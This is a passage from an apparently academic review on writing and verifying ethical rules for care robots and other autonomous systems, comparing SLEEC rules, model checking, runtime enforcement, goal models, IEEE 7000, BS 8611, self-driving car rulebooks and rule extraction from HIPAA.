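They count cancellation as a success because it prevents violations of norms and may reveal a gap for regulators or engineers to fill. For example, if no affordable detector can tell a sleeping person from an unconscious one, other teams would benefit from knowing that. Accepting cancellation as a proper result may also make a team less tempted to weaken a rule until the robot can meet it.

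This reasoning leaves out the people who would have used the robot. Getir Yaman and colleagues cite research that found more than 80 per cent of people in skilled nursing homes need daily help with dressing, and say that caregivers often cannot meet this need. Someone who has to wait until eleven in the morning for a carer may prefer an imperfect robot. Before cancelling, the team should compare the robot with the care people would actually receive without it.

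Calinescu and colleagues say that failure at any stage rules out deployment, but they do not say who has the power to enforce this. In most companies the decision would probably fall to managers who have already spent heavily on the project. The article lists the European Union's AI Act and data-protection regulation as binding on the ALMI home-care robot. These laws could keep some systems off the market, but neither requires a developer to complete this process or to stop because stakeholders disagree.

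A care provider could fill part of this gap by refusing to buy a robot until an independent reviewer has confirmed that the team completed every stage. The team should also agree at the start what would justify stopping and who will decide, because stopping gets harder as the costs mount.

### Turning assent and responsiveness into readings

The corrected ALMI rule about falls uses two measures, humanAssents and userResponsive. The robot must call within four minutes, but if the person is responsive and does not assent, it must not call for one minute.

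To get assent, the robot needs a microphone, speech recognition and software that asks the question and interprets the answer. Calinescu and colleagues suggest checking responsiveness by using deep learning to detect a response to "Are you okay?", but someone still has to decide what counts as a response. A groan could count, for example, even though the person may be unable to refuse an ambulance.

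Neither measure fits easily with York's formal definition, which allows no time to pass while the robot reads a measure. Asking a question and waiting for a reply takes many seconds. Engineers can resolve this by running the conversation separately and storing the answer for the rule to read, but somebody then has to decide how long the answer stays valid.

The stored answer can remain valid for much longer than a sensor cycle. Consent normally stands for days or weeks, until it expires or the person withdraws it, so a robot that makes ten decisions a second does not need to ask each time. The position of a moving arm, however, is out of date almost at once.

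The next table suggests how a team might treat three readings.

| What the robot needs to know | When to ask or check | When to discard the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the user consents to video monitoring | At installation, then every few weeks | As soon as the user withdraws consent |
| Whether a fallen person assents to a call | After each fall | When the person's condition changes |
| Whether a fallen person is responsive | Repeatedly until help arrives | After a few seconds |

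Someone who agreed to filming on Monday may say "turn that off" on Tuesday, so even if the robot can go weeks without asking for consent again, it must be able to recognise a withdrawal at any time. Calinescu and colleagues warn that inferring what people intend can take more computing power than is practical.

### Wrong and missing readings

A robot can follow the corrected rule perfectly and still do the wrong thing because a reading is wrong.

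| The person on the floor | What the robot concludes | What the rule then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Is unconscious | Responsive, does not assent | No call for one minute, and no duty to call afterwards |
| Wants an ambulance | Responsive, does not assent | The same |
| Is conscious and refuses | Unresponsive | A call within four minutes |
| Is conscious and refuses | Assents | A call within four minutes |

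These errors are not equally serious. Suppose a person on the floor has not agreed to a call, and stakeholders consider abandoning an unconscious person 20 times as bad as calling an ambulance for someone who refused it. If the robot estimates a probability *p* that the person is responsive, holding back is better only when 20(1 − *p*) < *p*, which means *p* must be above 20/21, or about 95 per cent. An engineer who set the threshold at 50 per cent would be making a different moral choice, by treating the two errors as equally bad.

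The SLEEC language cannot record this threshold or the robot's confidence in a reading. Getir Yaman and colleagues still listed probabilities as future work in 2025. For now, engineers can apply the threshold inside the detector and note it in the file, where stakeholders can question it.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* instead uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This suits vague conditions such as "highly distressed". But a rule about distress may also need to account for how likely the detector is to be wrong, which is separate from how distressed the person is.

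A reading may also be missing because the microphone has failed or the user has taken off the watch. York's definition does not allow for this. In the model, the clock cannot advance until the measure has a value, but in a real kitchen time keeps passing. The team therefore has to choose what the robot should assume when a reading is missing, and no single default suits every measure. If the robot doesn't know whether a fallen person is responsive, it should probably call for help, but if it doesn't know whether a visitor consents to filming, it should not film.

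### Checking a design against the rules

Before anyone builds the robot, engineers can test its design. They draw the control software in RoboChart, a diagram notation that shows the robot's possible states, such as idle or dressing, and what moves it from one to another. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the notation York also uses for the rules. The model checker FDR then searches for a sequence of events that the design allows and a rule forbids.

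Measures need special treatment in this comparison because an ordinary check would count reading the temperature as one of the robot's actions. A design that read the temperature every second would then fail a rule that calls for one reading, even though it doesn't matter how often the robot reads it.

Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore allow the design to read extra measures, in any order. The relevant events must still occur in the order and at the times the rule allows, and the design and the rule must use the same values. If the values could differ, a design could pass the curtain rule with the same user recorded as dressed in the design and undressed in the rule.

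When tested, the dressing robot failed a rule about abandoned dressing. The rule gives the user two minutes to agree to try again. If the user doesn't, the robot must then call support, provided the user agrees to the call. In the formal model, the rule also prevents the robot from calling support during those two minutes. In the counterexample, the user falls and agrees to a call, the robot starts calling, and the user then abandons dressing. The design requires the call to go through within one minute, but the rule blocks it for two.

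A domain expert agreed that one minute was too strict, so the proposed solution was to relax the deadline. Someone who has fallen could then wait longer for help because of a rule about putting on a garment. It would be better to rewrite the garment rule so that it cannot delay a call after a fall. The published rule about falls also has a one-minute limit, so the engineers would have to recheck any slower design against it.

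The design did pass the rule about falls:

```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
unless not assentToSupportCalls
unless emergency
```

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain this rule as a duty to call for help, for which the robot needs assent unless there is an emergency. But in York's definition, the last exception that holds decides the outcome, and "unless emergency" has no response. The rule therefore requires nothing in an emergency, and a robot that never called for help in one would pass the check. Verification compares a design with the rule as written, so it cannot detect that the rule differs from what was intended.

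The checks took 14 seconds for the drone and 863 seconds for the dressing robot, fast enough to repeat whenever the design changes.

### A call that comes one minute too late

In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, engineers mistakenly let the ALMI robot put its current task before an emergency. The robot is fetching ingredients when it detects a person on the floor. The original rule allows four minutes for the call if the person agrees. The checker returns a trace in which each "tock" represents one minute.

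| Tocks since the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot detects the person while fetching ingredients |
| 3 | It abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | It establishes that the person assents, and calls for support |

The design breaks the rule when the fifth tock occurs without a call. York's tool normally counts in seconds, so the limit there would be 240 tocks and the robot would call after 300.

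Counting in minutes keeps the trace short but makes the check less exact. If the person falls just after one tock and the robot calls just before the fifth tock after that, nearly five minutes have passed. Only four tocks separate the two events, so the checker would accept the delay. A team that needs a strict four-minute limit should use a smaller unit, although the analysis may take longer.

The engineers could satisfy the rule in two ways. The obvious one is to make the robot abandon the ingredients at once, which would bring the call forward to the second tock. The other is to cut one minute from the time between abandoning the ingredients and calling, but the robot would then keep fetching pasta for three minutes while somebody lay on the floor. Stakeholders who find this unacceptable need another rule that specifies when the robot must stop its current task.

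The published check uses the original rule, so a design that passes could still leave an unconscious person without help for four minutes. The engineers should add responsiveness to the design and check the new design against the corrected rule. The delay in this example would also break the corrected rule, because the person assents.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

A correct design does not guarantee correct behaviour, especially if the robot has learned components. Calinescu and colleagues propose training the robot on labelled examples of obeying and breaking the rules, such as falls with and without assent. They also propose *guardrails*, controls that monitor the robot and constrain its actions when a rule applies.

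Their description of one guardrail shows how a correction to a rule can be left out when the rule is built into software. The guardrail blocks an emergency call after a fall unless the person assents or an alarm takes priority. The description does not mention whether the person is responsive, although the corrected rule does. An engineer who followed it would again stop the robot from calling for help when the person is unconscious.

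De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, describe a separate piece of software that applies the rules while the robot works. It has three components:

1. The monitor takes in data from the robot's sensors and turns them into the conditions used in the rules. For example, it might turn a reading of 27 °C into "the room is too warm".
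2. The enforcer runs an executable version of the rules whenever a condition changes, and works out what the robot is obliged to do.
3. The executor translates each obligation into tasks and sends them to the robot.

The same group's longer article, *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, adds that these tasks override the ones the robot had already planned. The robot must first reach a stable state in which it can safely switch tasks. For a dressing robot, this might mean letting go of the user's arm before turning to the curtains.

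The researchers tested the software with nine rules for their rehabilitation robot. They generated 750 test cases with random values for the conditions and compared the software's output with the obligations that the rules specify. All 750 matched. The software took 76.1 milliseconds on average, and at most 104, to deliver an obligation after the conditions changed.

They also generated 110 artificial rule sets, with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses in each rule, and ran 50 tests on each set. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. It averaged 15 milliseconds for a set about the size of the self-driving car's, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for rule sets of the size people have written so far.

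The researchers conclude that the software enforces ethical principles effectively, but their tests supplied the conditions directly instead of using the robot's own perception. The tests show that the software applies the rules correctly when it has correct information, but not whether a robot can tell that a patient is in pain. If the robot misses the pain, nothing prompts the software to intervene.

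A system can also enforce a bad rule perfectly. The rule about showing the next exercise after a minute's rest has exceptions for a patient who has done too few repetitions, has already received encouragement, or has physical problems. The software checks each exception only if the earlier ones hold, with the following results for a patient in pain.

| Patient in pain | What the robot does |
|---|---|
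| Has finished the repetitions | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Has done too few, no encouragement yet | Encourages the patient |
| Has done too few, already encouraged | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |

The researchers chose this order so that the robot could tell a lack of motivation from a physical problem, and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary control software. Even so, few physiotherapists would want a robot to encourage a patient in pain before asking what was wrong.

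The researchers also demonstrated this rule on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. The prototype did not yet implement time limits, so they could not test the one-minute rest. This is a serious omission for a care robot, whose rules may require a call within two or four minutes.

### What to ask again after deployment

The people who wrote the rules had particular users, laws and surroundings in mind. When these change, the stakeholders have to revisit some of their decisions.

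| Change | Example | Questions to ask again |
|---|---|---|
| User | The user loses their hearing | Can they still answer the robot? Do the exceptions and time limits suit them? |
| Law | A new law requires notice of a certain kind of sensing | Which capabilities does it cover? Which rules with a legal label need revision? |
| Setting | The robot moves from a private home to a care home | Whose assent counts? Whom else can the cameras record? |
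| Machine | Engineers install a better camera | What can the robot now detect, and does this create new duties? |

Sometimes the team can keep the rule and improve a measure instead. If a deaf user is on the floor looking for a slipper and doesn't hear "Are you okay?", the robot may treat them as unresponsive and call an ambulance. The team could have the robot show the question on its screen or flash the lights.

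Individual preferences may not require a new rule either. De Sanctis and colleagues say that SLEEC rules reflect norms that society recognises, not individual users' preferences. Yet under one of the group's rules, the rehabilitation robot must not encourage a tired patient who prefers to exercise in silence. The rule is the same for everyone, and the robot fills in each patient's preference. Constants that installers set for a particular user work the same way.

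When a rule has to change, De Sanctis and colleagues' software can load the new version while the robot is running. This makes it easy to correct a mistake, but a manager tired of false alarms could also remove the rule about emergency calls in a few minutes. The stakeholders should therefore approve each change, and the team should repeat the checks of the rule set and the design before loading the new version. If the existing rule is dangerous, the team can switch off the function it governs in the meantime.

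Calinescu and colleagues want robots eventually to adapt to new norms by themselves, but consider how robots could do this without losing the guarantees from verification to be an open problem. The robot would also have to notice that something had changed. For now, carers and relatives are more likely to notice, so they need to know whom to tell and which decisions they can ask the team to reconsider.

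## Other methods for obtaining rules from stakeholders

A rule in the SLEEC language names the event that triggers it, the measures the robot reads and, if the team adds one, a deadline. Other methods may instead produce a list of values, a table of hazards or a numerical score. These outputs differ a good deal in how much an engineer can learn from them about what the machine must notice, know and be able to do to follow a rule.

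### Goal models

A goal model is a diagram that breaks an aim down into smaller aims until each becomes a task for a person or a machine. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, adapt goal models to SLEEC norms. They argue that rules alone don't show what the stakeholders wanted, or how a norm relates to the system's ordinary tasks. A program turns the finished goals into SLEEC rules, and three of the five authors also worked on Feng and colleagues' rule checker, so the method extends the SLEEC process more than it competes with it.

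Their example is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies. The patient can agree to full or partial monitoring and can change this choice later. The model therefore has functional goals (such as monitoring vital signs), adaptation goals (such as adjusting the monitoring when consent changes) and normative goals (such as obtaining consent). Stakeholders identify the normative goals using Townsend and colleagues' method of going from principles to proxies.

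A normative goal has 12 attributes. The first five after its name and type have no counterpart in the other goals.

| Attribute | Entry for the goal "Vital Signs Consent" |
|---|---|
| Type | Achieve (the alternative is "maintain") |
| Source | Healthcare and data-protection regulations; medical ethics |
| Class | Ethical, legal, social |
| Principle | Autonomy |
| Proxy | Assent or consent |
| Added value | Preserved autonomy and less intrusion on privacy |
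| Context event | The system meets the user |
| Condition | The patient knows the purpose and protocol, and consents to full tracking |
| Event | The system has obtained consent to full tracking |
| Definition | Monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised |
| Formal definition | If consent is full and the patient has not authorised a sensor, do not monitor with it |

The last two entries disagree. The formal definition applies only when consent is full, and a patient who has given full consent has presumably authorised every sensor. The definition doesn't cover a patient who agreed to some sensors and refused others. The translation into SLEEC uses neither definition. It turns the context event, condition and event into a rule that records consent when an informed patient gives it. On its own, this rule doesn't forbid any monitoring.

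A goal's tasks, such as "Obtain Consent Full Tracking", specify how to reach it. Each task has a name, a definition and five other attributes, which the program translates as follows.

| Task attribute | What the team writes down | Resulting SLEEC rule |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | What starts the task | When this happens and the precondition holds, start the task |
| Precondition | What must already be true | Part of the same rule |
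| Temporal constraint | A deadline or duration | Carry out the task within this time |
| Postcondition | What is true if the task succeeds | If true, record success; if not, report failure |
| Obstacle event | What should prevent the task | When this happens, do not carry out the task |

The first three attributes match slots in an ordinary SLEEC rule. The other two add the questions of how the system would detect that it had succeeded and what should stop it. A team that writes rules directly can easily skip both, as the ALMI team did when it left out what the robot should do if an emergency call failed.

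### A patient who withdraws consent

When Silva Junior and colleagues checked the rules for the body sensors, the software found a conflict between these two:

```
when AchievedApplyConsentPartialTrackingProtocol
then not PursuingTrackVitalsOutdoors

when StartTrackVitalsOutdoors
then PursuingTrackVitalsOutdoors within 300 seconds
```

They explain that the patient may switch to partial monitoring while the system is tracking them outdoors. The new consent rules out tracking, but stopping it would defeat the goal of monitoring vital signs. The conflict in the written rules is narrower. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, a ban without a time limit lasts only an instant, so the rules clash only if partial consent takes effect at the very end of the 300 seconds and tracking has not yet begun. A second later, tracking would be allowed again. The diagnosis was still useful because it got people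 to discuss a real problem.

Two requirements engineers and the system's engineer then met to negotiate, using the goal model and the diagnosis. The system's engineer explained that switching off the physical sensors would compromise the system. The group agreed that after switching to partial tracking, the system would anonymise the data and change how it transmits them. They removed the ban on outdoor tracking, revised the model and generated new rules.

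Sensors will therefore record patients outdoors even if they refuse outdoor tracking. No patient, doctor or lawyer took part in this decision. Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish "hard ethics", such as safety, which is non-negotiable, from "soft ethics", such as privacy and autonomy, which allow trade-offs. But their entry for the consent goal lists data-protection regulations as a source and "legal" as a class, so the group should have asked a lawyer before deciding.

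The sensors' lack of an off switch also came up late. None of the attributes covers whether the system can stop doing something, although a goal about consent depends on that ability.

### IEEE 7000 and the ranking of values

IEEE 7000-2021 is a voluntary standard for building ethical values into any kind of system. IEEE (2021) lists it as active, and ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) is the international edition of the same text. The standard describes the following steps and a process for keeping stakeholders informed throughout.

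1. The team describes how and where the system will operate, and identifies the first values and harms.
2. Stakeholders describe the system's likely benefits and harms, and the virtues and duties it affects. They use utilitarianism, virtue ethics, duty ethics and other traditions that suit the culture. The team identifies the values behind their answers, top management ranks these values, and the team compares the result with the law and international ethical guidelines.
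3. The team turns the ranked values into *ethical value requirements*, and these into requirements for the system.
4. Designers translate the requirements into features and choose *controls* that reduce the risks to each value.

A control may be a requirement for the system, or a policy or procedure for the organisation. Controls are therefore broader than SLEEC rules, which cover only what the robot does. For example, a care home could protect a resident's privacy by having staff close the curtains before the robot starts work, and the robot would then not need to detect whether anyone was undressed.

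ISO/IEC/IEEE warn that their standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as privacy. A team could therefore follow the standard's process correctly and still have to work out the events, measures and deadlines for each rule. ISO/IEC/IEEE also consider the standard better suited to systems designed for a known setting, such as a care robot for a nursing home, than to products that anyone might buy for any purpose, such as a camera system.

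Having top management rank the values makes somebody accountable for the ranking and makes the company more likely to pay for the result. It also takes the main value judgement away from the people who raised the values. In Townsend and colleagues' process, stakeholders do the weighing themselves, one rule at a time.

### BS 8611 and the search for hazards

BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, starts from what could go wrong. BSI published the first edition, *Robots and robotic devices*, in 2016 and replaced it in March 2023. Under the current scope, ethical hazards include psychological, social and physical hazards, and the guide is mainly for designers and managers.

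Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, report that the 2016 edition lists 20 hazards, including deception, loss of trust and infringement of privacy. It advises on protective measures for each hazard and suggests how to verify them. The guide defines an ethical hazard as anything that could harm people psychologically, or harm society or the environment. The ethical risk is the likelihood of such harm, which depends on how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

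They try the approach on RoboTed, an imaginary smart teddy bear that talks to a child and lets parents watch and listen remotely. They identify 13 hazards and rate four of the risks as high. The table lists three of the 13 hazards.

| Hazard | Risk | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child trusts the toy too much | The child cannot tell when parents are listening | High | Signal when the parents' mode is on, and use the parents' own voice |
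| Parents trust the toy too much | They rely on it to mind the child | High | Remove the child-minding function |
| Deception | The child believes the toy has feelings for them | Medium | Avoid language that suggests feelings |

An engineer can learn from each response roughly what to build or remove, but not when the robot must act or what it must sense. The RoboTed table also has no column for verification, although advice on verification is one of the standard's strengths. To verify the response in the first row, a team could ask children at random moments whether their parents were listening.

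The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* says the 2016 edition of the standard calls for "inherently ethical design" first, and for safeguards and protective measures where this is not practicable. A designer following this order would consider a motion sensor that takes no pictures before writing rules about who may see a camera's pictures.

Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) object in *X-HAZOP* that existing standards list ethical hazards without describing how to find them. They adapt a technique from safety engineering in which people combine a robot's functions with guide words such as "more", "late", "opposite" and "never" to form "what if?" questions. They tried it with five university researchers and 13 school students aged 13 to 17. The hazards they recorded include a user who has forgotten agreeing to monitoring and one who wrongly believes the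 robot is monitoring them.

The word "late" exposes a gap in the curtain rule. Suppose a dressed user asks for daylight while the robot is busy, then starts to undress before it reaches the window. The robot checked whether the user was undressed only at the time of the request, so the rule still requires it to open the curtains.

### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

A self-driving car may face a situation in which every available action breaks some rule. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe how nuTonomy, a developer of such cars, specified what the car should do then. They treat no outcome as infeasible, because the car must always choose an action, even if it is only the least bad one.

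In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives every possible course of events a score of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. A speed limit of 45 km/h could give a score of 1 if the car ever exceeds it, but then a car that had to speed for a moment would have no reason to slow down again. Scoring the time spent above the limit solves this. For collisions with people, one suggested score is the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will brake as hard as possible.

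The rules also have priorities, but some pairs may remain unranked. Course *x* is at least as good as course *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, *x* violates some higher-priority rule less. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with four paths past an obstacle.

| Path | Obstacle blocks it | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
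| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Avoiding a blocked path has the highest priority and keeping the path short has the lowest. The rules about the lane and the distance rank between these two but are not ranked against each other. Every other path is then better than *a*, and *c* is better than *d* because it is shorter, but *b* and *c* are not comparable. The car takes *b* if lane keeping ranks above distance, and *c* if distance ranks above lane keeping.

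Censi and colleagues value this freedom because it lets a specification leave open what nobody cares about. They say that, ideally, national regulation based on public discussion would set the priorities, and developers would resolve any remaining ambiguity. But if the obstacle is a cyclist, many people will care whether the car passes close to the cyclist or crosses the line, and a developer should not decide that alone.

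A SLEEC exception changes one rule in one situation, whereas a priority applies wherever two rules conflict. Priorities save a lot of writing and prevent the deadlocks that the SLEEC checkers look for, but they also remove the warning that a deadlock gives of a conflict. The car breaks the lower-ranked rule, even in a case that the people who ranked the rules may never have considered.

The two methods also differ in how new rules affect earlier decisions. Censi and colleagues prove that developers can rank an unranked pair, merge rules of equal rank or add a rule at the very bottom without reversing any earlier preference. A company can therefore write one basic rulebook and add local rules for each country. However, a team that discovers a serious new concern will want to put it near the top, where the guarantee does not apply. Adding an exception to a SLEEC rule has no such guarantee,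 because the exception is meant to change an earlier decision.

A rulebook contains little about how a car would follow its rules. Its scores describe what happens in the world, so stakeholders can agree to minimise the energy of a collision without considering how the car would detect a person or estimate the impact.

### Extracting rules from legal text

Sometimes the norm is already written down. *Managing Ambiguity and Traceability in Regulatory Requirements* (Breaux and Antón, 2007) extracts requirements from the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US law on health insurance and medical data. An analyst marks up each sentence by hand, and a program sorts the marked phrases into slots. Domain experts then check the resulting tables for errors in interpretation.

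One obligation concerns notices about privacy:

| Slot | Phrase from the regulation |
|---|---|
| Subject (who acts) | A group health plan of a certain kind |
| Act | Must provide |
| Object | A notice under this section |
| Target (who receives it) | Any person |
| Condition | Upon request |

The method also has an "instrument" slot for how somebody performs the act. This is the closest it comes to recording means, but the slot stays empty if the law does not specify any. Here, the notice could arrive by post or on a screen. Legislators sometimes leave such gaps on purpose. For example, another provision requires "reasonable" efforts to notify people, so that its meaning can change with technology.

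Ordinary grammar can also make a rule ambiguous. Patients have a right to "inspect and obtain" a copy of their data, which could mean that they must inspect the data before receiving the copy. A companion report, *Impalpable Constraints* (Breaux and Antón, 2007), discusses a sentence advising patients to request corrections if some condition holds. A careless analyst may apply the condition to the corrections instead of the request, and a machine built on that reading would check the condition at the wrong point.

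Exceptions often appear in a different paragraph or section from the rule. For example, one statement in the regulation forbids an organisation that has agreed to restrict a patient's data from disclosing them, while a separate statement permits disclosure for emergency treatment. Breaux and Antón turn such cross-references into links between rules. Breaux obtained 146 statements from four sections of the regulation, including 100 obligations and 34 permissions, connected by 168 links. Since he did the markup alone, the study does not show how often two analysts would read the same sentence differently.

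In this method, experts can correct an interpretation of the law but have no opportunity to add a norm that the legislators left out. The method suits data protection, where the law is detailed, but it would produce very little about the curtains.

### The curtain request in a goal model and a rulebook

A team using Silva Junior and colleagues' attributes might record a normative goal with privacy as its principle and visual privacy as its proxy. It could then describe the task of opening the curtains like this:

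| Task attribute | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Triggering event | The user asks the robot to open the curtains |
| Precondition | The user is dressed or highly distressed |
| Temporal constraint | Within 30 seconds |
| Postcondition | The curtains are open |
| Obstacle event | The user starts to undress |

To complete this task, the robot has to detect whether the user is undressed, whether the curtains are open and when the user starts to undress. None of these abilities is in the dressing robot's inventory, so the table usefully shows the engineers what is missing. The obstacle event also covers a user who undresses after asking.

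But the precondition now combines the two exceptions and no longer shows that obeying the user is the default. If the precondition fails, the task doesn't start, so the robot would refuse silently unless the team added a second task to explain the refusal. The table doesn't define "highly distressed" either.

For a rulebook, the team would score outcomes. Suppose dressing takes ten more minutes, and the rules are to minimise time spent in severe distress, visible while undressed, and waiting for daylight, in that order of priority. The scores below, in minutes, are invented.

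| What the robot does | Distress, calm user | Distress, upset user | Visible while undressed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the curtains at once | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Waits until the user is dressed | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Puts a dressing gown on the user, then opens them | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With only the first two options, the robot waits if the user is calm and opens the curtains if the user is upset, as the SLEEC rule requires. If the robot can also generate the dressing gown option, the rulebook selects this better solution for a calm user without anyone having to write it into a rule.

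The result is worse for an upset user. Opening the curtains at once avoids one minute of distress, and distress has the highest priority, so the robot exposes the user for ten minutes instead of fetching the gown. The team could correct this by counting only distress beyond the first five minutes, and the robot would then fetch the gown for both users. Somebody would have to choose the five-minute cutoff, as with the threshold for "highly distressed" in the SLEEC rule.

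The rulebook contains no duty to explain a refusal unless the team adds one. It also requires the robot to predict how long someone will stay upset, which is much harder than detecting that they are upset now.

### Side by side

| Method | Starting point | What people write down about means | How they settle a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLEEC rules | Principles and capabilities | Trigger, measures and deadline | Add an exception to a rule |
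| Goal models | Principles, capabilities and functions | The same, plus signs of success and obstacles | Revise the goals and generate new rules |
| IEEE 7000 | Benefits, harms, virtues and duties | Controls in the system or the organisation | Follow management's ranking of values |
| BS 8611 | Ethical hazards | Protective measures and ways to verify them | Judge which risks are acceptable |
| Rulebooks | Law, ethics and driving culture | The outcome to score, but not how to sense it | Follow the higher-priority rule |
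| Extraction from law | A regulation | An instrument, if the text names one | Follow the exceptions in the text |

A team can combine these methods. It could extract the legal duties from the regulations, use the guide words to find concerns that no law covers, and write both as SLEEC rules. The questions about success and obstacles would improve those rules even if the team never drew a goal model. Scores are worth the extra effort where a partial violation is much better than a complete one. For example, an emergency call made ten seconds after the deadline breaks a SLEEC rule just as a call made the next day does.

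Like the SLEEC language, the goal attributes and the rulebook's scores provide no way to state how reliable a reading must be before the machine acts on it. A team using any of them should also ask how reliable the reading must be for each condition the machine has to infer, such as distress or consent.
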